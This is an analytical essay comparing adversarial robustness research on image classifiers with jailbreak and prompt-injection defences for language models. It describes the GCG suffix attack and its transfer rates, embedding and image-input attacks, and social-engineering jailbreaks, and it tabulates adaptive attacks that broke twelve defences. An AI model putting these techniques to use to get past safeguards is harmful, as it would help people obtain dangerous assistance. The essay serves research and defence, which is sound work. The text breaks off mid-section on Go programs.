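# Does the failure to make image classifiers robust predict the same for language models?

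## The argument from image classifiers to language models

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text. Both are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and both can fail badly when someone deliberately attacks them. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, have tried since 2013 to protect image classifiers, with limited success. Many people infer from this record that developers will never get language models to refuse dangerous requests reliably.

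The usual example of an image classifier being fooled comes from labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017). The group altered a photograph of a tabby cat too slightly for a person to notice, and Google's InceptionV3 classifier then labelled it guacamole.

Chatbots fail in a way that looks similar. A chatbot trained to refuse requests for help with, say, making a weapon refuses when a user asks plainly, but may answer when the user rewords the request. This can take very little effort. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected the requests that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 still refused under their automated attack. One of the researchers reworded each request, spending at most thirty seconds on it, and GPT-3.5 then answered nearly all of them.

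### Terms

The altered cat is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually set a limit in advance on how much the attacker may change, called the perturbation bound. A digital picture stores brightness as numbers from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by up to 8. In symbols, |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one and ε is the bound. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, needed a bound of only 2/255 to make a classifier label a cat as guacamole. The attack failed when the altered picture was tilted by 22.5 degrees, but with a bound of 8/255 Athalye produced a picture of a cat that was still classified as guacamole at tilts of up to 45 degrees.

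Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In a black-box attack, they see only the model's answers. In an adaptive attack, they know which defence is in use and design the attack to defeat it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against worst-case adversaries.

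A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, though studies differ on the threshold. In prompt injection, the attacker instead targets the model's user, by planting instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect what the model does. NIST attributes much of this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

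Average-case robustness is how a system holds up under ordinary use and typical attacks. Worst-case robustness is how it holds up under the best attack that exists. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for an input x as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), taken over all x′ in C(x),

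where f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs open to the attacker, and d measures how far the output moves. Any attack that somebody has actually found gives a lower bound on δ*, since the possible damage is at least that large. A failed attack gives no upper bound at all; for that one needs a mathematical proof.

The two kinds of robustness can differ greatly. According to *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, image models match human judgement extremely well on ordinary tests but still have failures that are "basically impossible to find by chance".

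### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Image classifiers never became robust, although researchers worked on the problem for a decade under favourable conditions.
2. Jailbreaks are the same kind of problem, or a harder one.
3. Nothing in the way developers guard and deploy language models makes up for that.

Therefore language models will fail too.

One can accept the documented history of image classifiers and still reject the claim that jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples, which is a judgement about two problems. The premise about guarding and deployment concerns whole systems, in which a developer may put a separate filter in front of the model, keep the weights secret and close the accounts of suspicious users. Zou and colleagues had already encountered what looked like such a filter on Claude's chat interface, but they gave it little weight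 because detectors of this kind had "universally failed" in vision. Their defence of the premise about deployment therefore also relies on the history of image classifiers.

### Two forms of the argument

The inductive form of the argument is that researchers have failed to make image classifiers robust, so they will probably fail at the similar problem of making language models robust. The a fortiori ("with stronger reason") form adds that the problem is harder for language models, so success is even less likely.

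Zou and colleagues made the argument by induction. They asked what it would mean for current safety training if attacks on language models followed the same pattern as attacks on vision systems. Attacks on vision systems were still widespread, and developers almost never used the best defences, which took too much computation, lowered ordinary accuracy and stopped only narrowly defined attacks. They wrote that "historical precedent" suggested looking for wholesale alternatives to repairing a model after the fact. Matt Fredrikson, a co-author, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that there was no convincing way to stop the attacks.

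"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" left open whether language models would prove as hard to defend as image classifiers, and reported some evidence that they might not. Its attack succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and very rarely on Claude 2. The researchers suspected that this was partly an artefact of how they had built the attack. They had developed it on open models trained on output from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and attacks on image classifiers carry over much better between closely related models.

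The clearest statement of the argument is a fortiori. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, made it in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), which he gave in July 2024 to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that 129 people attended the meeting. Carlini compared the guacamole cat with a chatbot that refuses a question and then answers a rephrased version of it. The classifier and the chatbot both seem to work until someone searches for the worst case. He said his own field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and had made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do.

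Researchers had failed to make image classifiers robust despite having unusually good tools for finding attacks. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, gradually adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can use the same procedure to adjust the picture instead, so that the errors increase. As Carlini put it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Nobody can search ordinary software for bugs this way. Carlini reckoned he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, yet researchers kept publishing ineffective defences at top conferences.

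Language models lack these advantages. Nobody can write down a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model has given dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise. Researchers use stand-ins, which cannot guarantee that every other phrasing of an attack will fail. The search is also over separate words, so plain gradient descent does not apply. Carlini expected a stream of claims that nobody could check. "You all have a harder problem, and maybe less time," he told the audience. He advised them to avoid any problem that is a strict superset of adversarial examples, meaning one that cannot be solved without also solving adversarial examples: "Because if it is, you're going to lose." He added that there were lots of ways to choose differently, but did not list them. He later co-signed *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which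 gives a fuller version of the argument.

In this talk, "harder" means both harder to solve and harder to check. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini granted that it might be a lot easier. An image has something like a million continuous dimensions, while a prompt may have a thousand words, each from a list of about a hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). But he worried that he would have no way of knowing whether anyone had succeeded. He also granted that his field may have set itself too hard a problem by giving attackers the entire model and letting them alter any pixel. The a fortiori form of the argument is therefore well supported for checking defences but much weaker for building them. The talk did not consider that whatever makes attacks hard for an honest evaluator to find also makes them hard for an attacker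 to find.

### Which differences matter

The inductive form of the argument assumes that language models resemble image classifiers, so any difference that bears on why image defences failed weakens it. If the difference makes language models harder to defend, however, the argument becomes the a fortiori form. That form assumes that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, so only a difference that makes them easier to defend can weaken it.

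| Difference from images | Inductive form | A fortiori form |
|---|---|---|
| Text comes in discrete units, so gradient search works less well | Weaker: the method that broke image defences does not carry over directly | Weaker for building defences, stronger for checking them |
| A harmful answer has no formal definition | The problems are less alike | Stronger |
| The attacker has no perturbation bound | The problems are less alike | Stronger, if attackers can search the larger space |
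| Developers can keep weights secret and watch users | Weaker | Weaker, except for models with public weights |
| Misuse gives developers a reason to pay for defences | Weaker: cost helped keep image defences out of use | Weaker, to the extent that cost was the obstacle |

The lack of a bound on how much an attacker may change a prompt is not clearly an advantage for the attacker. An image attacker with no bound can succeed immediately by replacing the picture with a different one. According to Schwinn and colleagues, researchers used this fact to check their own tests, because a defence that survived unlimited changes had probably just confused the attack. They found that, as of early 2025, attacks on language models still took considerable manual effort even without a bound. Zou and colleagues explain that no bound is needed for language models because no change to a prompt's wording, large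 or small, should unlock harmful content.

The point about cost is an inference from their account of vision, and it could matter a good deal. "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole," Carlini said in Vienna. A company that fears its model could help someone make a weapon may accept expenses that nobody would accept to keep a classifier from mistaking a cat for guacamole.

### Three conclusions

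"Language models will fail too" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together:

- No model will resist every attack.
- Nobody will be able to verify that a defence works.
- Developers cannot prevent serious misuse in practice.

*A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) had already distinguished robustness to worst-case attacks from robustness to practical ones. NIST likewise describes two separate challenges, that full robustness may be mathematically impossible and that defences are difficult to evaluate.

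The easiest of these claims to support is that no language model will resist every attack. The failure to make image classifiers robust and the similarity between the two problems are enough to support it, however a company deploys its model. It is also the least informative claim about harm, because a single successful attack makes it true, even if a team of experts took several months to find that attack.

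The claim about verification could hold even if someone built a robust model. Carlini raised this worry in his answer to Gleave, and others share it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) blame faulty evaluations for part of the lack of progress in vision. They expect the problem to be worse for language models, where tests cost more and have more parts that can go wrong. Even a simple success rate is imprecise. If half of 150 test prompts get past a defence, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. That interval covers only new prompts of the same kind as those in the test, and an adaptive attacker would try other kinds. However, a defence may still work even if nobody can verify it.

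Whether developers can prevent serious misuse depends heavily on the premise about guarding and deployment. It also depends heavily on how much an attack costs, how much skill it takes, and whether anyone notices in time, none of which can be learned from the record on image classifiers. Carlini defended the worst-case view by arguing that if a determined adversary cannot make a model misbehave, it will not misbehave by chance either. That is right, but an expert's success does not show that an ordinary criminal will also succeed, or that the model will misbehave by accident.

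By 2026 some researchers held the first of these views but doubted the last. In MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026), the discoverers of a new prompt injection method maintain that no amount of training will fully solve the problem. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, who admires their work, says in the same article that leading models are "much harder to prompt-inject now", but that it is unclear whether this will be enough. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Gleave as fairly bearish about defences until recently, but he has become more hopeful. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from a FAR.AI event, drew on two years of attacking safeguards and reported that some were improving but all were still vulnerable. There had been much less progress against attackers who could alter a model's weights,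 so openly released models could still be misused even if every closed model resisted attack.

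## What happened to robustness in image classifiers

### Why tiny changes work

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried on every network. One network labelled a set of altered pictures as ostriches. Another test used handwritten digits. A network still classified about half of them correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but it got every one wrong after chosen changes about a sixteenth as large. Many altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, an effect now called transfer.

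Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples work mostly because many small changes to the input add up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the products to get a score. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount, each change increases the score. The total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of values.

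A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Take an average weight of 0.01, a figure chosen only for illustration, and shift each value by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary digital picture can record:

150,528 × 1/255 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in a simple two-class classifier, this raises a class's probability from 1% to about 79%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.015, so ordinary testing does not reveal the weakness.

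Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. Their version took a single step, shifting every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increased the network's error. It fooled one digit classifier 89.4% of the time. When they mixed such examples into the training data, the figure fell to 17.9%. This was an early form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks generated against it as it learns.

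Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are much less linear around a picture than the linearity explanation assumes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated the number of independent directions in which a picture can vary while a network remains confident that it shows, say, a cat. For an ordinary network on small pictures with 3,072 values, the number was about 3,060, whereas real pictures of one class vary in only about 20. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in nearly every direction, and any picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust. This is a correlation, supported by a simplified mathematical model, and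 it does not show how to train a network with small enough regions.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a precise goal:

minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ in S ]

θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and S is the set of changes within the perturbation bound. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is, and E is the average over pictures. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer minimization, the developer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of pictures and then trains the network to label the altered pictures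 correctly.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small steps that increased the loss and moving the picture back inside the bound whenever a step took it outside. For a handful of pictures, they restarted this search from 100,000 random points and reached nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

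They tested the method on CIFAR-10, 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest attack with a bound of 8/255. They called this "still far from satisfactory" but also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences appeared to do better. A defence can hide the gradient, the signal that attacks follow to increase the error, while leaving the classifier as fragile as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called the effect obfuscated gradients and distinguished three kinds:

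- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the pixel values, and rounding has no useful slope.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence alters the picture or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, because the defence passes the picture through a very long chain of computations.

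Attackers can get around all three. They can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, average over many random runs, or reformulate the problem to remove the long chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing them claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences depended on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not depend on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy under attack. The ninth defence, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% when the attacker's changes to the image were limited to about half the size.

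Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors meant to catch altered pictures so that a classifier could reject them, and defeated them all. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, a separate network, caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker did not know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together as one network, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than they needed without the detector. They could also defeat detectors whose weights they could not see, by training a similar detector and using the attacks that beat it against the original, but they had to know how the original was trained.

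Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost none had used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless used existing techniques to get past all thirteen recent defences they tried, and cut the accuracy of most to that of an undefended model. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they chose them before they knew the results.

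*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each attack had to be tailored to the defence it targeted. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark, now tests whether language models can break published image defences without human help.

The mistakes continued at least until 2024, when IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, published a defence that Carlini attacked in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The developers' own attack had raised the classifier's accuracy, which should have warned them that something was wrong. After a trivial correction, accuracy fell from 92% without an attack to 5% under attack.

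This appears to be SABRE, which *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes at more length. SABRE's developers reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to half the brightness range. That is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every picture plain grey. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist and a screenshot of the SABRE paper, and the model found the problem. The developers revised their code three times, and Carlini broke all four versions. The last version had 4% accuracy under attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

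### The record on the standard benchmark

The best defences are a better guide to what was possible than these broken ones, which show how often researchers misjudged their own work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a score when somebody finds a stronger attack. The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255.

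| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, as published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best entry of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best entry of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best entry of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model was still first in April 2026, and the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026, though somebody may have published a better result elsewhere. Accuracy under attack rose by about 22 percentage points between the 2018 and 2020 entries, and by about 8 between 2020 and 2024. Carlini said in Vienna that the early trend had made him fairly optimistic, since accuracy would have reached roughly 90% by 2024 if it had continued. He called the slowdown a plateau, but a very slow climb is a fairer description,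 because the share of pictures on which the best model fails still fell by almost a quarter after 2020.

Even these figures may be too high, since AutoAttack is not the strongest possible attack. Adding a method called MeanSparse to the 2024 model seemed to raise its accuracy under attack to 75.28%, but a better attack brought that down to 73.10%, lower than the model's accuracy without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the top entry on RobustBench gets 75.22% of unaltered pictures right but only 42.66% under attack.

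The table also understates how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust, because its undefended model is old. The best ordinary classifiers now get nearly every CIFAR-10 picture right. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same design and finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Scale and the human ceiling

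Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented that year's leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They asked whether adversarial training had stalled because nobody had done enough of it. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial images and fitted formulas that predict robustness from model size, data and computing power. The formulas helped them set the record, but also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ elementary calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Their own best model had taken somewhat more than 10²¹, so the prediction extends far beyond anything they tested. It also assumes that training methods do not improve.

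People do not reach 100% on this test either. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled the best model. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have got all the others right. This is partly because the attack had sometimes changed what a picture showed. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their original labels.

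Without those 727 pictures, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points. Faulty test pictures therefore help explain why nobody can score 100%, but not why the model does worse than people. The comparison also favors people somewhat, because the attack targeted the model and not them. Two years later, Salvatore and colleagues still judged networks to be "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

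### What certified defences guarantee

A stronger attack could lower any of these scores. Developers of certified defences avoid this problem with a verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematically that no change within the bound can make the network misclassify a given picture. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy under the worst allowed attack lies between this figure and the accuracy under AutoAttack.

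The two figures can be very close. For one network from 2020 on RobustBench, the verifier proved robustness for 32.24% of pictures, and the network classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. But it got only 44.73% right without an attack. Researchers still do much of this work on small networks and small pictures. The 2026 study used networks with seven layers and, on its hardest dataset, a bound of only 1/255.

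A certificate also covers only changes within its bound. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes attacks on certified defences, including the Shadow Attack. If the proof is correct, such an attack can succeed only by making a change that the proof does not cover.

### What counts as failure

Ten years of work raised the best defences' accuracy under attack from zero to almost 74%. Whether 74% is a failure depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who must make the model misread one particular picture will fail about three times in four, but one who can choose among ten random test pictures has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The second case is often the relevant one for security.

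Accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker can see. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy when the attacker had its weights, 64.2% against attacks built on a separately trained copy, and about 86% against attacks built on a copy without adversarial training, which is almost as much as with no attack. Stronger black-box attacks were possible, so these figures overstate the benefit of keeping the weights secret. The leaderboard does not measure that benefit, because it assumes that the attacker has full access to the network.

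Carlini's concession that the problem may have been too hard rests on this assumption. The assumption also qualifies the claim that researchers worked under favourable conditions, because full access to the model made defences hard to build as well as easy to test.

Rando and colleagues defend the study of small bounded changes. They call it a "toy" problem that nobody has solved, and consider solving it necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. They argue that there is little hope for vaguer problems if researchers cannot make progress on one this well defined.

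The argument is sound for the size of the change, because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who may make tiny or large ones. It does not apply to access, because a classifier can fail when the attacker has its weights and still resist an attacker who can only submit pictures and see the answers. The record therefore supports the first premise for attackers who have the weights, which anyone can get once a developer publishes them. It is much weaker evidence for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers.

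## Whether jailbreaks are the same problem

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, inventing scenarios that got a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Automatic searches like those that break image classifiers had mostly failed on text. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published one that worked, which made it much more plausible that jailbreaks and adversarial examples are the same kind of problem.

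### An automatic search for jailbreaks

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a short suffix, which usually looks like gibberish. The search favours suffixes that make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, since a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to help. Gradients give only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG uses these estimates to pick out promising replacements, tries some of them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats.

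The search requires access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on small open models, using 25 harmful requests at once. A suffix found on Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of 100 new requests, and one found on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. They then searched on two or four open models together and tried the resulting suffixes on closed models. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each closed model tried to fulfil.

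| Model | No attack | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The figures for PaLM-2 are somewhat inflated, because the researchers took eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. They also found that a long search could overfit. The suffixes kept improving against the open models while getting worse against the closed ones, so the models shared only part of the weakness.

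Accounts differ on how well such attacks transfer in 2026. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that gibberish suffixes still work but that transfer from open models works "a bit less well". He suggested that attackers have trouble finding an open model that resembles their target because companies' training methods have diverged. This fits the 2023 results, in which the most vulnerable closed model was GPT-3.5, whose output had been used to train Vicuna. CyberScoop describes its podcast episode with Fredrikson, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), as covering jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The description doesn't date those attacks, and Fredrikson may have meant the GCG work, which he co-wrote. Neither source gives a success rate, so the size of any decline is unknown.

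Gleave added that many of the most effective jailbreaks are now "a bit like social engineering a rather credulous individual", for example by falsely claiming to be a licensed expert. These jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples less than gibberish suffixes do, because people can see why a false claim of authority might persuade, but not why a classifier mistakes an altered cat for guacamole.

### The cycle of defence and defeat

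Some researchers expected language model defences to repeat the history of image defences. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned of another round of faulty evaluations. Their early example was a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which another group published a month after the GCG attack appeared. The guarantee assumed that the attacker's prompt would contain a recognisably harmful request, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues bypassed the defence with a prompt that did not.

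Two years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, the largest test so far. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The developers of MetaSecAlign, for example, had reported a success rate of 2%, and a standard set of ready-made attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

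| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
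| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every trial |

The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, where more than 500 participants collectively beat every defence tested. On a selected subset of cases, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

Researchers have proposed and broken defences for language models in a pattern that closely matches the one in vision, but the attacks were different. Gradients broke most of the image defences. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the twelve language defences, because they still find such attacks unreliable on text. They relied on people and on language models that proposed and refined prompts. They conclude that testing these defences is more like ordinary computer security, where experts craft an attack for each target, than like research on adversarial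 examples. The results show that language defences fail as often as image defences did, but not that they fail for the same reason.

Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten targeted prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions may look innocent. The study also set no limit on computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. In the tests of filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence scores, which a company does not have to reveal.

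The three defences that relied on training may not have used the best kind. Nasr and colleagues compare them to early image defences that trained on a fixed set of attacks and failed against new ones. For images, training gave meaningful robustness only when developers generated fresh attacks throughout the training, as Mądry and colleagues did. The failure of training on a fixed set of attacks does not show how well training on fresh ones would work for text.

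### Why language models may be harder to defend

Rando and colleagues think language models make several things difficult, including generating fresh attacks throughout training. Adversarial training for images needs a loss, a set of allowed changes and a search for the worst of those changes. In a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they argue that jailbreak researchers have no satisfactory version of any of these.

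Jailbreaks have no agreed loss function because harm has no formal definition. Researchers first checked the model's answer for certain phrases. They now usually use a second language model to judge whether the answer is harmful, but many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Human judges are not always better, since someone without expertise can hardly tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

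Jailbreaks have no agreed set of allowed changes to the input, because an attacker may type anything. Rando and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear which attacks should count. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it will get a harmful output but learn nothing from it. If the weights are public, the attacker can also retrain the model. This attack would be pointless to study in image classifiers, because anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong.

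GCG's search is also slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to find one 20-token suffix. Rando and colleagues call such searches "close to random search" and note that human experts still find the strongest attacks.

Finally, jailbreak results are hard to reproduce. Companies change their closed models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an attack six months later may be testing a different system.

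These difficulties do not all support the same conclusion. Unannounced updates and unreliable judges make it hard to know whether a defence works, but they do not help an attacker get past it. The lack of a loss and a bound also makes a defence harder to build, because developers cannot train against a worst case they cannot specify. A slow search hampers both developers and attackers, although the competition suggests that it hampers attackers less, since patient, inventive attackers can do without an algorithm.

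Rando and colleagues also consider the view that the field is already making progress because newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be generally true of typical attacks, but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved. A related post on ICLR Blogposts attributes most of the practical gains to closed systems with many components. If that is right, the gains are weak evidence that the models themselves have become robust.

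Carlini co-wrote the GCG paper, "The Attacker Moves Second" and the position paper, and had already broken many of the image defences. So the view that the two fields share a history comes largely from a small circle of researchers. The judgement that language models are harder depends on that view, though the success rates do not.

### Whether text leaves less room for attack

The main argument that language models should be easier to defend is that text is discrete. An attacker can shift a pixel value slightly but can change a token only by replacing it with another, and a reader can usually see the difference.

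By a rough count, an attacker has far fewer options with a short text suffix than with a small image. With the vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that Carlini assumed in his talk, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, which is still far too many to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a bound of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, which gives up to about 17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images. But an attacker who can write a whole prompt of 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ options, more than the image allows. The defender's advantage with text therefore depends partly on limiting the length of the attack.

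Carlini replied in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that a defence for text may be easier to build but is harder to check. His earlier work had shown that a failed attack on text can be misleading. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that the automatic text attacks of the time could not reliably break models trained to refuse. When those attacks failed, brute force could still find inputs that worked, so the models were vulnerable but the attacks were too weak to show it. Carlini and his colleagues conjectured that better attacks on text would succeed, and GCG appeared the following month.

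Schwinn and colleagues (2023) avoided the discreteness of text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker who has the weights can change those numbers directly, just as an image attacker changes pixels. This made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin a compliant answer to every harmful request in their test, after fewer than nine steps on average, though some of the answers then broke down into repetition. GCG needs hundreds of steps, with hundreds of trials in each, to attack the same model through its text.

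The comparison suggests that discrete text slows the search for attacks without making the model more robust. This can still help a company a good deal if it keeps its weights secret, because its users can only type. It doesn't help once the weights are public, and anyone who has them can retrain the model instead of using jailbreaks.

#### Models that also read images

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, which gives attackers a continuous input again. In the same study, Carlini and colleagues slightly altered pictures and easily made such models produce profane or otherwise harmful text. They had struggled to do this through text alone, so the kind of input made a large difference to how easily they could find an attack. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) is a later example of work on attacks through pictures.

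The record on image classifiers applies quite directly to language models that accept images. The developer has to protect the image input against small changes, a problem nobody has solved, and the fact that text is discrete does not protect that input. The attacker still needs the model's weights or a similar enough model to develop the attack on.

#### Go programs

The board game Go offers a test without any continuous input, because players choose from a limited number of legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but an earlier team trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. Amateurs could beat this opponent, and people can easily learn to avoid the trap.

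Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to favour the defender. The program was already superhuman, the attacker had few options each turn, and playing robustly should not conflict with playing well. They tested three defences:

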